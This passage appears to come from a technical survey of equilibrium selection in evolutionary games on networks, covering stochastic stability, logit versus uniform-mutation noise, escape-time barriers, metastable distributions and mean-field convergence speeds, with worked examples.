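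Ellison explains the subtraction using the example of a mouse evolving into a bat, which Weidenholzer retells. Suppose the change takes two mutations, and the first gives the mouse a flap of skin. If an animal with only the flap dies at once, both mutations must occur together, and the wait is about 1/ε². If the flap lasts until the second mutation, the two can occur far apart, and the total wait is about 2/ε. For ε = 0.001, that is 2,000 periods instead of a million.

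The same thing happens on the four-by-four grid with α = 1, where a square block of four A-players is an equilibrium. Starting from all-B, two diagonally adjacent agents mutate to A. The two agents adjacent to both now have two A-neighbours out of four, so they can switch too, completing the block. One more mutation, by an agent diagonally adjacent to a corner of the block, can lead everyone else to switch to A. The minimum is three mutations in total, but the block has a radius of 1, so the modified cost is only 2 and the expected wait for all-A is of order 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. Leaving all-A takes at least four mutations, so all-A is stochastically stable.

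Ellison's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the resistance is 2 from X to Y and 1 from Y to X, 10 from X to Z and 9 from Z to X, and every route between Y and Z goes through X. The minimum-resistance tree has a total resistance of 10 when rooted at X and 11 when rooted at Y or Z, so X is stochastically stable. But X doesn't meet Ellison's condition, because its radius is 2 and its modified coradius is 9. The set {X, Y} does meet it, with a radius of 10 and a modified coradius of 9, so the theorem still rules out Z.

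### What the logit rule changes

When the noise η is small, a logit agent chooses an action whose payoff is d below that of the best response with probability of about exp(−d/η). This mistake therefore has resistance d, whereas every mistake has resistance 1 under uniform mutations. The tree theorem applies to both rules, but under logit we have to add up the resistances of the mistakes instead of counting the mistakes.

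In the dormitory example, now with logit choice, summed payoffs and one revision at a time, the first student to switch from all-B to A gives up 9. The second gives up 6, because there is now one A-user to match, the third gives up 3, and the fourth is indifferent. Leaving all-B therefore takes a total payoff loss of 18. Leaving all-A takes successive losses of 18, 15, 12, 9, 6 and 3, or 63 in total. The difference is 45, which equals α times the number of links, as the Gibbs formula requires.

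Both rules select all-A, but logit does so by a wider margin. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, the resistance to leaving all-A is 1 + α times the resistance to leaving all-B under uniform mutations, and (1 + α)² times under logit. Resistance under uniform mutations depends only on the width of each basin, while under logit it also depends on how much payoff agents lose as they cross it. The risk-dominant action has the advantage in both respects. Sandholm proves that every noisy best-response rule in a broad class selects the risk-dominant equilibrium when everyone meets everyone and payoffs come from pairwise matching.

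The order of mistakes matters too. If the first three students in the dormitory could all err at once, each would give up 9, for a total of 27 instead of the 18 they give up by erring one at a time. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, therefore restates Ellison's theorem in terms of the most probable path and finds that path with Dijkstra's algorithm, using −log(probability) as the length of each step. Weidenholzer notes that Alós-Ferrer and Netzer have a version of the radius-coradius theorem for logit.

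On a network with summed payoffs, the logit cost of a mistake is the fall in the potential Φ. On the four-by-four grid, Φ starts at 32 at all-B and falls through 28 and 27 to 26, then rises to 28 at the block, where the population can rest. It dips to 27 and climbs to 36, where two full rows play A and the population can rest again. It then dips to 35 and climbs to 64 without falling again. The falls add up to 6 + 1 + 1 = 8. Ellison's correction subtracts the radius of each of the two resting points, which is 1, and leaves 6. This is the difference between the starting potential, 32, and the lowest potential on the path, 26, so the corrected sum equals the height of a single barrier.

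### Where the two rules disagree

The standard game is no longer a reliable guide to which equilibrium survives when some agents have many more neighbours than others. Consider a star, in which one hub is linked to six leaves that have no other neighbours, and let α = 1.

| error rule | cost of leaving all-B | cost of leaving all-A |
|---|---|---|
| uniform mutations | 1 | 1 |
| logit, summed payoffs | 2 | 8 |
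| logit, averaged payoffs | 1 | 2 |

Under uniform mutations, a single mistake by the hub can lead all the leaves to switch in either direction, so both equilibria are stochastically stable regardless of which is risk-dominant. Under logit noise, only all-A is stochastically stable. With summed payoffs, a mistake by the hub has high resistance, and the least-resistance path out of all-B starts with two leaves switching. With averaged payoffs, the hub switches first. The game has no potential in that case, so the Gibbs formula doesn't apply, but the tree method still does.

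The two rules can also select opposite equilibria. Weidenholzer describes an objection by Kim and Wong, and illustrates it by adding a third action C to the earlier example in which A is risk-dominant but B is payoff-dominant. A C-player always gets −3W, while an A-player who meets a C-player loses 2W and a B-player loses W. In a population of 100 where everyone meets everyone, if W is above 294, a single C-player makes B the best reply for everyone else. Under uniform mutations, one mistake is therefore enough to move the population from all-A to all-B, and all-B becomes the long-run outcome.

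Kim and Wong's objection relies on people choosing C as readily as they make any other mistake. Under logit with averaged payoffs, the first person to play C would have to give up more than 880 in payoff. Leaving all-A through ordinary switches to B requires a total loss of only about 91, so C doesn't make all-A easier to leave. Leaving all-B requires a loss of about 41, so logit still selects all-A. The objection is a serious problem for uniform mutations, but much less of one for rules under which people avoid disastrous mistakes more than trivial ones.

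Sandholm's three-equilibrium game separates the rules further. It also includes the probit rule, under which payoffs have normally distributed shocks and a mistake that gives up d costs d²/4. These are the cheapest trees, again in ninths of the population:

| error rule | rooted at Low | rooted at Middle | rooted at High | selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform mutations | 2 | 6 | 7 | Low |
| logit | 11 | 10 | 11 | Middle |
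| probit | 15.25 | 7.5 | 5.75 | High |

Leaving Middle takes few mistakes, but each one lowers the payoff by 3 or 6, so Middle is much more stable under logit than under uniform mutations. Probit penalises large losses even more heavily. For games with just two equilibria, Sandholm finds the exact condition under which all such rules agree. For every *a* ≥ 0, one action's payoff must be ahead by at least *a* in a larger set of population states than the other's is. When payoffs come from pairwise matching, this condition reduces to risk dominance.

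In *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, Staudigl (2012) concludes from examples like these that stochastic stability won't provide a robust general theory of equilibrium selection. Staudigl instead works out the selected equilibrium for each rule separately, in games between two separate populations. Staudigl's conclusion seems too pessimistic for the standard game, at least when every player meets every other player.

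### When the noise is small but not zero

Stochastic stability is defined in the limit as noise goes to zero, and studying large populations adds a second limit as the population goes to infinity. In Sandholm's setting, taking these limits in either order selects the same outcome, provided we count states close to an equilibrium along with the equilibrium itself. The order can matter when agents imitate one another instead of choosing noisy best replies.

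At a fixed noise level, however, the equilibrium selected in the limit can differ from the most likely one. Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, propose dropping the limit. They call an outcome ε-stable if it has the highest long-run probability under the actual error model and noise level. In the standard game with logit choice and summed payoffs, all-A is ε-stable at every noise level.

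An example from Azomahou and Opolot shows that a stochastically stable state can be less likely in the long run than another state when the noise is small but positive. Three players all revise every period in a game equivalent to the standard one with α = 1. Each plays a best reply with probability 1 − ε = 0.99 and otherwise draws an action from a mistake distribution. Leaving all-A takes three mistakes and leaving all-B takes one, so all-A is stochastically stable. But if players who err at all-A pick B 90% of the time, and those who err at all-B pick A only once in 100,000 draws, all-B has a long-run probability of 0.71, against 0.28 for all-A. With this mistake distribution held fixed, all-A becomes the more likely state once ε is low enough. Azomahou and Opolot avoid this by changing the distribution along with ε. At ε = 0.0001, a more lopsided distribution again gives all-B a probability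 of about 0.70.

They also report simulated mixing times of over 10⁸ periods at ε = 0.01 and over 10¹⁵ at ε = 0.0001, which look too high. At ε = 0.01, the players leave all-A with probability about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per period and all-B with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which implies a mixing time of around a million periods. The same calculation gives around 10¹² periods at ε = 0.0001. A million periods is still a long time for three players to settle into their long-run behaviour.

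## How a barrier becomes a mean escape time

As the noise level η falls, the mean time the process takes to leave an equilibrium grows like exp(Γ/η). The number Γ is the barrier. On a fixed network, if T is the escape time, then

η · ln E[T] → Γ as η → 0.

Halving η roughly squares the mean escape time. With summed payoffs, Γ depends only on the potential Φ, so we can compute Γ without simulating the process.

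### The barrier

Think of Φ as height above sea level and of each equilibrium as a summit. To get from a summit to a higher one, a walker first has to lose some height, and the best route is the one that loses the least. Mountaineers call this unavoidable drop the summit's prominence. The barrier is the same thing for action profiles. For an equilibrium x,

Γ(x) = min over paths of { max over profiles z on the path of [Φ(x) − Φ(z)] },

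where a path changes one agent's action at a time and ends at an equilibrium with higher Φ. The lowest profile on the best path is a saddle.

For all-B on the four-by-four grid with α = 1, this gives the barrier of 6 from the previous section. No profile has a higher Φ than all-A, so the barrier for leaving all-A has to be defined relative to a chosen destination, here all-B. The path from all-A to all-B with the smallest drop in Φ crosses the same saddle, where Φ = 26, so the barrier is 64 − 26 = 38.

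For a general Markov chain, the barrier depends on the resistance of each step as well as the heights of the profiles. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, point out that under the logit rule, where a step's resistance is just the fall in Φ, only the lowest value of Φ along a path matters.

When the process stops at an intermediate equilibrium, the escape time can depend on a larger barrier than the drop in Φ below its starting value. Suppose Φ starts at 10 at one equilibrium, falls to 7, rises to 20 at a second equilibrium, falls to 14 and then rises to 30. Leaving the first equilibrium takes about exp(3/η) revisions and leaving the second takes about exp(6/η). The time to reach the top therefore has an exponent of 6, even though Φ never falls more than 3 below its starting value. This is why Montanari and Saberi's general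 result takes the worst case over all starting profiles, not just all-B.

### Why the easiest path dominates

Different escape routes have different exponents, and at low enough noise the smallest exponent dominates. If one route has a barrier of 1 and another has a barrier of 1.5, the process takes the first about 150 times as often at η = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as often at η = 0.05. The noise must be lower if there are many routes with the higher barrier. A thousand routes with a barrier of 1.5 would together carry most of the escapes at η = 0.1, but less than 5% of them at η = 0.05.

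Detailed balance gives a short proof that the process can't get out much faster than exp(Γ/η). If it starts at x, the probability that it is at z after t revisions is at most π(z)/π(x), which equals exp(−[Φ(x) − Φ(z)]/η). Every way out passes through some profile at least Γ below x, and there are at most 2ⁿ of those. So the probability of getting out within t revisions is at most

2ⁿ · t · exp(−Γ/η).

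If t = exp((Γ − ε)/η) for some small positive ε, this goes to zero with η.

The process doesn't take much longer than exp(Γ/η) to escape either. Before escaping, it stays mostly near x but spends a fraction of its time of order exp(−Γ/η) at the saddle. From there, its probability of crossing doesn't vanish as η falls. This argument requires the process to return to x quickly after each failed attempt, so there must be no deeper trap nearby.

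Cirillo, Nardi and Sohier (2014), in *Metastability for general dynamics with rare transitions*, prove both halves in Freidlin and Wentzell's general setting, where only the transition cost of each step is known. They also show that the process almost always leaves through a gate, a set of saddles that every best path crosses. On the four-by-four grid, the patterns with exactly three A-players in a connected group form such a gate.

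Cirillo and colleagues' theorem doesn't require a potential. In place of −Φ, they use a "virtual energy", the rate at which a profile's long-run probability vanishes as noise goes to zero. This extends the law to averaged payoffs on irregular networks, where Φ can't be used. But computing the virtual energy in general means finding minimum-weight trees, and they say the formula is intractable for most practical purposes.

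### Two players, solved exactly

We can calculate everything for two agents joined by one link. Let α = 1. A revising agent picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(β)) if the other agent plays B, and with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−2β)) if the other agent plays A.

Let T_B be the mean number of revisions from all-B to all-A, and T_M the mean number from a mixed profile, where one agent plays each action. From all-B, each revision produces a mixed profile with probability p, so

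T_B = 1/p + T_M.

From a mixed profile, the A-player revises half the time and goes back to B with probability 1 − p. The B-player revises the other half of the time and switches to A with probability q. Otherwise nothing changes. So

T_M = 1 + ½(1 − p)T_B + ½(1 + p − q)T_M.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives T_M = (1 + p)/(pq), and therefore

T_B = 1/p + (1 + p)/(pq) = 2exp(β) + 3 + exp(−β) + 2exp(−2β).

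For the journey from all-A to all-B, we swap the roles of the actions, replacing p with 1 − q and q with 1 − p:

T_A = 1/(1 − q) + (2 − q)/[(1 − q)(1 − p)] = 2exp(2β) + exp(β) + 3 + 2exp(−β).

At β = 5, T_B is about 300 revisions and T_A is about 44,200.

Φ is 1 at all-B, 0 at the mixed profiles and 2 at all-A, so the barrier is 1 from all-B to all-A and 2 in the reverse direction. The table shows how accurate the law is for the move from all-B to all-A.

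| β | exact mean time T_B | exp(β) | 2exp(β) | η · ln T_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 18 | 7.4 | 14.8 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 300 | 148 | 297 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 44,056 | 22,026 | 44,053 | 1.07 |

The last column tends to 1 slowly because the factor of 2 in front of the exponential adds η · ln 2. When estimating a barrier from simulations, the slope of ln T against β is a better estimate. Between β = 5 and β = 10, it is 0.998.

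At β = 5, T_A/T_B is 147.4, close to the long-run odds of all-A against all-B under the Gibbs distribution, which are e⁵ ≈ 148.4. The two nearly agree because over a long run the process crosses equally often in each direction, so the ratio of the mean times equals the ratio of the time spent on each side. The small difference comes from the mixed profiles. The process spends about half its mixed time after last visiting all-A and half after last visiting all-B, which adds about 1 to the weight of each side and makes the ratio (e¹⁰ + 1)/(e⁵ + 1) ≈ 147.4.

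### The factor in front of the exponential

The law for η · ln E[T] does not determine constant factors in E[T], so the mean time could be exp(Γ/η) or a thousand times that. Formulas with an explicit factor are called Eyring–Kramers formulas, after two scientists who studied diffusion between potential wells in work that Auletta and colleagues date to around 1935.

Bovier and Manzo, in *Metastability in Glauber dynamics in the low-temperature limit*, find the factor for finite chains that satisfy detailed balance, which include logit choice with summed payoffs. For each saddle z, let b be the probability that the next revision takes the process back towards x, and f the probability that it takes the process forward to the other side. If the saddles aren't adjacent to one another, then

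E[T] ≈ exp(Γ/η) / C, where C = sum over saddles of bf/(b + f).

(If the well contains several profiles as high as x, we multiply by their number.) The relative error is exponentially small in β.

Each term of the sum is a rate of crossing. In the long run, the fraction of time the process spends at z is exp(−Γ/η) times the fraction it spends at x. When the process is at z, the probability that it last came from x's side is b/(b + f), because detailed balance gives the process the same statistics backward in time as forward. It then steps forward with probability f.

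The two-player game has two saddles, and at low noise b and f are both 1/2. Each saddle contributes 1/4, so C = 1/2 and the mean time is about 2exp(β), as in the exact solution. The first mistake takes about exp(β) revisions, and the factor of 2 arises because half the time the agent who made it revises next and undoes it.

Bovier and Manzo's method treats the chain as an electrical circuit in which each possible step is a resistor. The mean escape time is the long-run probability of the well divided by the circuit's capacity, a measure of how easily current flows from x to the destination. Capacity is easy to bound. Removing resistors can only lower it, which gives a lower limit, and any guess at the voltages gives an upper limit. Jacquier (2025) notes in *Exploring metastability in Ising models* that finding good bounds can still be demanding in practice, because it requires detailed knowledge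 of the saddles.

The factor also shows how the mean escape time depends on the size of the network. Bovier and Manzo apply their theorem to the Ising model on a wrapped square grid, where a cluster must reach a critical size before it spreads. The factor depends on this critical size but not on the size of the grid, because a larger grid has more places where the cluster can form, and this cancels the smaller chance that any particular agent revises next. So as the grid grows, the mean number of revisions stays the same and the number per agent falls.

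### Why the escape time is nearly exponential

In the two-player game at β = 5, the time to reach all-A has a mean of 300 revisions but varies widely between runs. It is within 30 revisions in about 9% of runs and more than 900 in about 5%. These figures are close to those for an exponential distribution, under which the probability of waiting longer than s times the mean is exp(−s).

Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues (2014) explain in *Asymptotically exponential hitting times and metastability* why the escape time is approximately exponential. The process makes many attempts to leave the equilibrium, and almost all of them fail. After each failure it returns to the equilibrium and starts afresh, because a Markov chain has no memory of earlier attempts. The number of attempts until the first success therefore has a geometric distribution with a tiny chance of success, which looks exponential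 on a long time scale. The argument holds whenever returning is much quicker than escaping, even without detailed balance.

One consequence is that a convention doesn't wear out. If all-B has already lasted 1,000 revisions, its expected remaining life is still about 300.

An older bound, by David Aldous and Mark Brown, limits the error of the exponential approximation when the chain starts from its long-run distribution. The error is at most r/(1 + r), where r is the relaxation time (a measure of how quickly the chain's starting state stops mattering) divided by the mean hitting time. For the move from all-A to all-B at β = 5, the relaxation time is about 297 revisions and the error is below 0.007. The bound is no use for the move from all-B to all-A, which is usually the interesting one. The long-run distribution puts 99% of its weight on all-A, so a process that starts from it is usually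 already there. Fernandez and colleagues avoid this problem by starting the process at the metastable state.

The exponential approximation is worst at very short times. Suppose 100 separate pairs play the two-player game at β = 5, with one of the 200 agents revising at each step. If each pair's escape time were exactly exponential, the first pair to reach all-A would do so after about 300 revisions in total. The actual figure is about 390, because a pair needs at least two revisions of its own before it can switch. Fernandez and colleagues develop a separate notion of early exponential behaviour for such cases. Such cases matter in large networks, where the change can start anywhere and may succeed somewhere very early.

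### Hitting times and mixing times

The literature measures the speed of these processes in several ways, and they can differ enormously.

A hitting time is the first time the process reaches a particular profile or set of profiles. Montanari and Saberi study the time to hit exactly all-A. They define its typical value as the time by which the process, starting from the worst profile, has reached all-A with probability 1 − 1/e. For an exponential distribution, this is the mean. Each agent in their model revises once per unit of time on average, so their times are in revisions per agent.

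At low noise on a fixed network, the process takes about as long to escape from all-B to A's basin as it does to hit all-A, because it moves quickly from the basin to all-A. The two times can differ greatly on a large network at a fixed noise level. On the ring of 1,000 agents with α = 1 and η = 1, all-A is so rare in the long run that the mean time to hit it is at least of the order of 10¹² revisions, even though nearly all agents play A long before then.

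The mixing time is the number of revisions after which the distribution of the process is close to its long-run distribution, whatever the starting profile. "Close" usually means a total variation distance of at most 1/4, where the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the two-player game at β = 5, the mixing time is about 410 revisions, far less than the 44,200 it takes to leave all-A. A process that starts at all-A is already close to its long-run distribution, so only the shallower well at all-B delays mixing.

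The same holds more generally. Jacquier quotes a theorem that η times the logarithm of the mixing time tends to the barrier of the most stable equilibrium other than the global one. The theorem is for the Metropolis rule, which is similar to logit but accepts every improving switch. The exponent is the same under logit because each possible switch is at least half as likely as under Metropolis, and at most equally likely.

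### Metastable distributions

Auletta and colleagues use probability distributions to describe what agents do before the process escapes, which the escape time doesn't measure. They call a distribution (ε, T)-metastable if a process that starts from it has a distribution within total variation distance ε of it for at least T steps. The pseudo-mixing time is how long the process's distribution takes to get within ε of a metastable distribution from a given set of starting profiles. If the metastable distribution is the long-run one and the set contains every profile, this is the ordinary mixing time.

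To find metastable distributions, we can restrict the long-run distribution to a set S of profiles. The bottleneck ratio B(S) is the probability that a process started from this restricted distribution leaves S at the first revision. That revision moves the distribution by a distance of exactly B(S), and each later revision moves it by at most B(S), so it stays within ε of the restricted distribution for at least ε/B(S) revisions.

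In the two-player game at β = 5, the bottleneck ratio of all-B is p, or 1/149. With ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees 14 revisions. All-B actually stays within 0.1 for about 30 revisions, still only a tenth of the mean escape time. These guarantees cover only the period before the process is likely to have left, so they are a poor guide to when it will leave.

From a mixed profile, the process goes to all-A or all-B almost at once, with nearly equal probability, and then stays there. The metastable distribution is half all-A and half all-B, which describes our uncertainty about where the process went, not the behavior of any single run. Auletta and colleagues' proof fails for mixed profiles when A is risk-dominant. They argue that a process starting from such a profile soon comes close to the long-run distribution, but at β = 5 that distribution has 99% of its weight on all-A, and the process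 takes about 200 revisions to come within even 1/4 of it. Their theorem, that every starting profile leads quickly to some metastable distribution, still holds if we use the half-and-half mixture instead.

A pure coordination game shows why distributions can be useful. Each of n players earns 1 if everyone chooses the same action and 0 otherwise, so Φ is 1 at the two unanimous profiles and 0 elsewhere. From any other profile, players mostly choose at random, because a single player's choice rarely affects the payoff. Within about n ln n revisions, the process is close to uniform over the non-unanimous profiles, and stays so for a time of order 2ⁿ. With 20 players and low noise, each revision has about a 1 in 524,000 chance of producing unanimity.

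The barrier here is zero, since players can reach unanimity without lowering Φ. The process takes so long because it has to reach one of the two unanimous profiles by chance, out of a million profiles. At fixed n, this delay is part of the factor in front of the exponential, which the low-noise law ignores. If n is large, that factor can matter more than the exponential.

Auletta and colleagues also study two networks, one of which is the complete graph, where every player is linked to every other. The game there pays 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so neither action is risk-dominant. Let k be the initial difference between the numbers of players choosing each action. If β is at least 8 ln n/n and k² > 16 ln n/β, the process is close to consensus on the majority's action within n⁴ revisions. With 1,000 players and the lowest β allowed, a split of 523 to 477 is enough. When β grows faster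 than ln n/n, the time this consensus lasts grows faster than any power of n.

On the ring, β must grow faster than ln n. If A is risk-dominant, two adjacent A-players are nearly always enough to produce all-A within a time of order n². With only d isolated A-players, the probability that A fails to take over in that time is at most about 1/(2ᵈ + 1). For the ring of six under best response, the exact failure probabilities were 1/3 for one A-player and 1/15 for the alternating pattern, against bounds of 1/3 and 1/9. So when few agents start on A, the process soon settles into a mixture of all-A and all-B that lasts for a time of order exp(2β). If neither action is risk-dominant, the weights in the mixture are almost equal to the shares of agents who started on each action, and the agents' positions on the ring matter little.

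### Which games have them

Auletta and colleagues left open whether other potential games behave the same way. Ferraioli and Ventre, in *Metastability of the Logit Dynamics for Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, answer this for sequences of games with one game for each number of players n. They call a sequence well-behaved at a given β if, once n is large, every set of profiles is either easy or hard to leave. That is, every set has a bottleneck ratio either above 1/p(n) or below 1/q(n), where p is a fixed polynomial and q is a fixed function that grows faster than any polynomial.

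They prove that in a well-behaved sequence, the process gets from any starting profile to a metastable distribution in polynomial time, and the distribution then lasts for longer than any polynomial. The proof divides the profiles into groups that the process explores quickly but leaves slowly, plus a remainder that it leaves quickly. On the complete graph, the theorem covers β = c/n for any constant c > 1, including noise levels that Auletta and colleagues couldn't handle. At these levels, a majority for one action lasts, but exact consensus does not.

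The theorem assumes that β is high enough for mixing to be slow, but also that β times the largest change in Φ from a single switch grows no faster than a polynomial. Above that limit, logit choice is almost best response, which can take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium in some potential games. This doesn't happen in coordination games on networks with bounded degree, because each improving switch raises Φ by at least a fixed amount and Φ can't exceed 1 + α times the number of links. Best response therefore stops after a number of switches at most proportional to n.

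The well-behaved condition is much harder to check because it concerns every set of profiles. Ferraioli and Ventre acknowledge that their result is "in a sense existential". Their procedure for finding the metastable distributions searches through sets of profiles, and even a network of ten agents has 2¹⁰²⁴ such sets.

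## When everyone interacts with everyone

On the complete graph, all agents are in the same position, so we can track the number z of agents playing A instead of searching through sets of profiles. This reduces the 2ⁿ profiles to n + 1 states. Because agents revise one at a time, z changes by at most one per revision. The process is therefore a birth-death chain, and there is an exact formula for its mean escape time.

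Take averaged payoffs first. A B-player has z A-players among its n − 1 neighbours, so it gains (2 + α)z/(n − 1) − 1 by switching to A. An A-player has only z − 1 of them. The next revision adds an A-player with probability p_z and removes one with probability q_z, where

p_z = [(n − z)/n] · 1/(1 + exp(−β[(2 + α)z/(n − 1) − 1])),

q_z = [z/n] · 1/(1 + exp(β[(2 + α)(z − 1)/(n − 1) − 1])).

### The exact mean escape time

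Let t_z be the mean number of revisions the chain needs to get from z A-players to z + 1. If a revision removes an A-player instead of adding one, the chain first has to climb back to z. This gives

p_z t_z = 1 + q_z t_{z−1}.

Now multiply both sides by π_z, the long-run probability of having z A-players. Detailed balance says that π_z q_z = π_{z−1} p_{z−1}, so

π_z p_z t_z = π_z + π_{z−1} p_{z−1} t_{z−1}.

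The last term has the same form as the left-hand side, one step lower down. Unrolling it all the way to zero leaves π₀ + π₁ + … + π_z on the right. The mean time from all-B to the first moment when m agents play A is therefore

E[T] = sum over z from 0 to m − 1 of (π₀ + … + π_z)/(π_z p_z).

Everyone has n − 1 neighbours, so the Gibbs formula holds with (n − 1)η in place of η:

π_z ∝ C(n, z) · exp(Φ(z)/[(n − 1)η]),

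with Φ(z) = (1 + α)z(z − 1)/2 + (n − z)(n − z − 1)/2. The binomial coefficient C(n, z) counts the profiles with exactly z A-players. For n = 2, the sum gives back the exact two-player result from the previous section.

### The barrier grows with the population

At low noise, the largest term dominates the sum, and that is the one where π_z is smallest. We can find the barrier by adding up what agents lose on the way there. An agent who switches to A when z others already play it loses 1 − (2 + α)z/(n − 1). The loss starts at 1 and falls in a straight line, reaching zero once a share 1/(2 + α) of the population has switched. The total is n times the area of a triangle with height 1 and base 1/(2 + α):

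Γ(all-B) ≈ n/(2(2 + α)).

On the way out of all-A, the loss starts at 1 + α and reaches zero after a share (1 + α)/(2 + α) has switched, so

Γ(all-A) ≈ n(1 + α)²/(2(2 + α)).

For α = 1, the barriers are n/6 and 2n/3. These formulas ignore rounding, which matters a little in small groups. In the dormitory of ten students, the exact barriers with averaged payoffs are 2 and 7, compared with 1.7 and 6.7 from the formulas.

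Summing payoffs instead of averaging them multiplies every loss by n − 1, so both barriers grow as n² rather than n. With 100 agents and α = 1, the barrier out of all-B is 17 with averaged payoffs and 1,683 with summed ones. Averaging is the natural choice if each agent meets one random member of the population per period, while summing fits if each agent interacts with all 99 others.

Either way, a large well-mixed population at low noise takes about as long to escape an equilibrium as any population can. The next question is how low the noise must be for this to hold.

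### Fixed noise and a growing population

Keep averaged payoffs, hold η fixed and let n grow. Write x for the share of agents playing A. A revising agent picks A with probability

f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−β[(2 + α)x − 1])),

and was already playing A with probability x. Each revision therefore changes x by (f(x) − x)/n on average. Over n revisions, or one per agent, the random fluctuations largely cancel in a big population, and x follows the differential equation dx/dt = f(x) − x. This is the mean-field approximation. The share comes to rest where

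x = 1/(1 + exp(−β[(2 + α)x − 1])).

The solutions are the points where the graph of f, an S-shaped curve over the interval from 0 to 1, meets the diagonal. At x = 0 the curve's height is 1/(1 + exp(β)), the probability that an agent picks A when everyone else plays B. Economists call this probability the initial error rate. It is above the diagonal, so the share of A-players always rises at first when it starts from zero.

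For α = 1 and β = 4 (η = 0.25), the curve drops below the diagonal at x = 2.4%, rises above it at 23.5%, and drops below it again at 99.97%. The low and high crossings are stable rest points. The middle one is a tipping point, and it lies below the best-response threshold of 1/3 because noise adds A-players faster than it removes them when few agents play A. A large population that starts at all-B drifts up to 2.4% and stays there for a very long time.

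With more noise, the left end of the curve lifts. The low rest point moves up and the tipping point moves down until they meet, and beyond that noise level neither exists. At the meeting point the curve just touches the diagonal, so its slope β(2 + α)x(1 − x) equals 1. Combining this with the rest-point equation gives

β = 1/(1 − x) + ln[(1 − x)/x] and 2 + α = 1/[βx(1 − x)].

Each x between 0 and 1/2 gives one critical β and the α it belongs to.

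| α | critical β | critical η | initial error rate | share playing A where the rest points meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 11.9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.36 | 6.0% | 18% |
| 1 | 3.11 | 0.32 | 4.3% | 12% |
| 2 | 3.59 | 0.28 | 2.7% | 8% |

When α = 1, all-B stops being metastable once η exceeds about 0.32, and the population then moves steadily to the high rest point.

With summed payoffs, agents behave as they would with averaged payoffs and a β that is n − 1 times as large. At a fixed η, a growing population therefore moves deeper into the metastable regime. A hundred agents with summed payoffs and α = 1 would need η above about 32 to escape quickly.

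### How fast the population moves above the threshold

Other authors had noticed that noise above a critical level leaves a single rest point. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, showed that below this level the expected wait until most agents play A grows exponentially with n. Above it, the expected number of revisions per agent before that happens stays below a limit that does not depend on n.

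They also give a simple sufficient condition. If β ≤ 2, any α > 0 is enough for a fast escape. If β > 2, it is enough that

α > (exp(β − 1) + 4 − e)/β − 2.

For α = 1 this guarantees a fast escape up to β ≈ 3.07, very close to the true limit of 3.11.

At β = 3, just on the fast side, a large population takes about 16 revisions per agent to go from all-B to a majority for A. It spends most of that time around x = 12%, where f(x) is only 0.008 above x. At β = 3.1 this gap is much smaller, and the same shift takes more than 50 revisions per agent. Kreindler and Young prove that, at fixed β, the time grows as the inverse square root of the distance between α and its critical value. For typical parameters, they report times of 20 to 50 revisions per agent.

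These results show that a sharp prediction does not always require tiny noise and an absurdly long wait, a common worry about stochastic stability. At β = 3, the only rest point has 99.7% of agents playing A. The noise is high enough to remove the trap at all-B but low enough that almost nobody errs once A has taken over, because an error then lowers an agent's payoff by 2, compared with 1 at all-B.

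The differential equation is exact only in the limit of infinite n, but *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) gives an argument that doesn't use it. Suppose f(x) − x is at least c whenever x is at most 1/2. Then every revision raises the expected share of A-players by at least c/n until a majority plays A, so the expected wait is at most 1/c revisions per agent for any n. At β = 3 this bound is about 127 revisions per agent. That is eight times the mean-field answer, but it holds for every population size, provided agents respond to the share in the whole population, themselves included.

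Escape can also be faster when agents have less information. In a variant of Kreindler and Young's model, each revising agent sees only d randomly chosen others. If α > d − 2, a single A-player in the sample is enough to make A the best reply, and escape is fast at every fixed noise level once the population is large enough. With α = 1, d = 2 and β = 10, a very large population gets from all-B to a majority for A in about ten revisions per agent. If the same agents could see everyone, the wait would be extremely long. Small samples help A because an agent who sees a disproportionate number of A-players adopts A, while one who sees too few just keeps playing B, as it would have anyway.

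Kreindler and Young point out that a large population behaves the same way whether the hidden payoffs behind the logit rule change at every revision or stay fixed for each agent.

### The entropy correction to the barrier

Below the critical noise level, escape times grow exponentially with n, but more slowly than the low-noise barrier of n/6 would suggest. That barrier includes only what agents lose along the way, not the number of ways to choose who switches. With 100 agents, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ ways to pick the 33 who switch to A, and each is a separate route out of all-B. This number grows exponentially with n, so in a growing population it reduces the exponent of the escape time.

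For large n, C(n, xn) is roughly exp(nH(x)), where H is the same entropy function as in the second derivation of the logit rule. The long-run probability of a share x is then roughly proportional to exp(nψ(x)), with

ψ(x) = β[(1 + α)x² + (1 − x)²]/2 + H(x).

The peaks and troughs of ψ are exactly the rest points of the mean-field equation. If x_L is the low rest point and x_M the tipping point, the mean escape time grows like exp(nG), where G = ψ(x_L) − ψ(x_M).

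| β (α = 1) | η | exponent per agent ignoring entropy, β/6 | exponent per agent with entropy, G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.11 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.67 | 1.04 |

At high β, G is close to β/(2(2 + α)) − H(1/(2 + α)), which for α = 1 is β/6 − 0.64. As β falls toward the threshold, the entropy correction cancels almost the whole barrier.

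With 100 agents, α = 1 and β = 4 (η = 0.25), the exact sum gives a mean of about 8.1 million revisions from all-B to a majority for A, or 81,000 per agent. The low-noise estimate exp(Γ/η), with Γ = 17, is far larger, at 3 × 10²⁹ revisions. Still, 81,000 revisions per agent is a very long time, and doubling the population makes it about 4,500 times longer. At β = 3 (η ≈ 0.33), a much larger population would need only 16 revisions per agent.

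### The same model in physics

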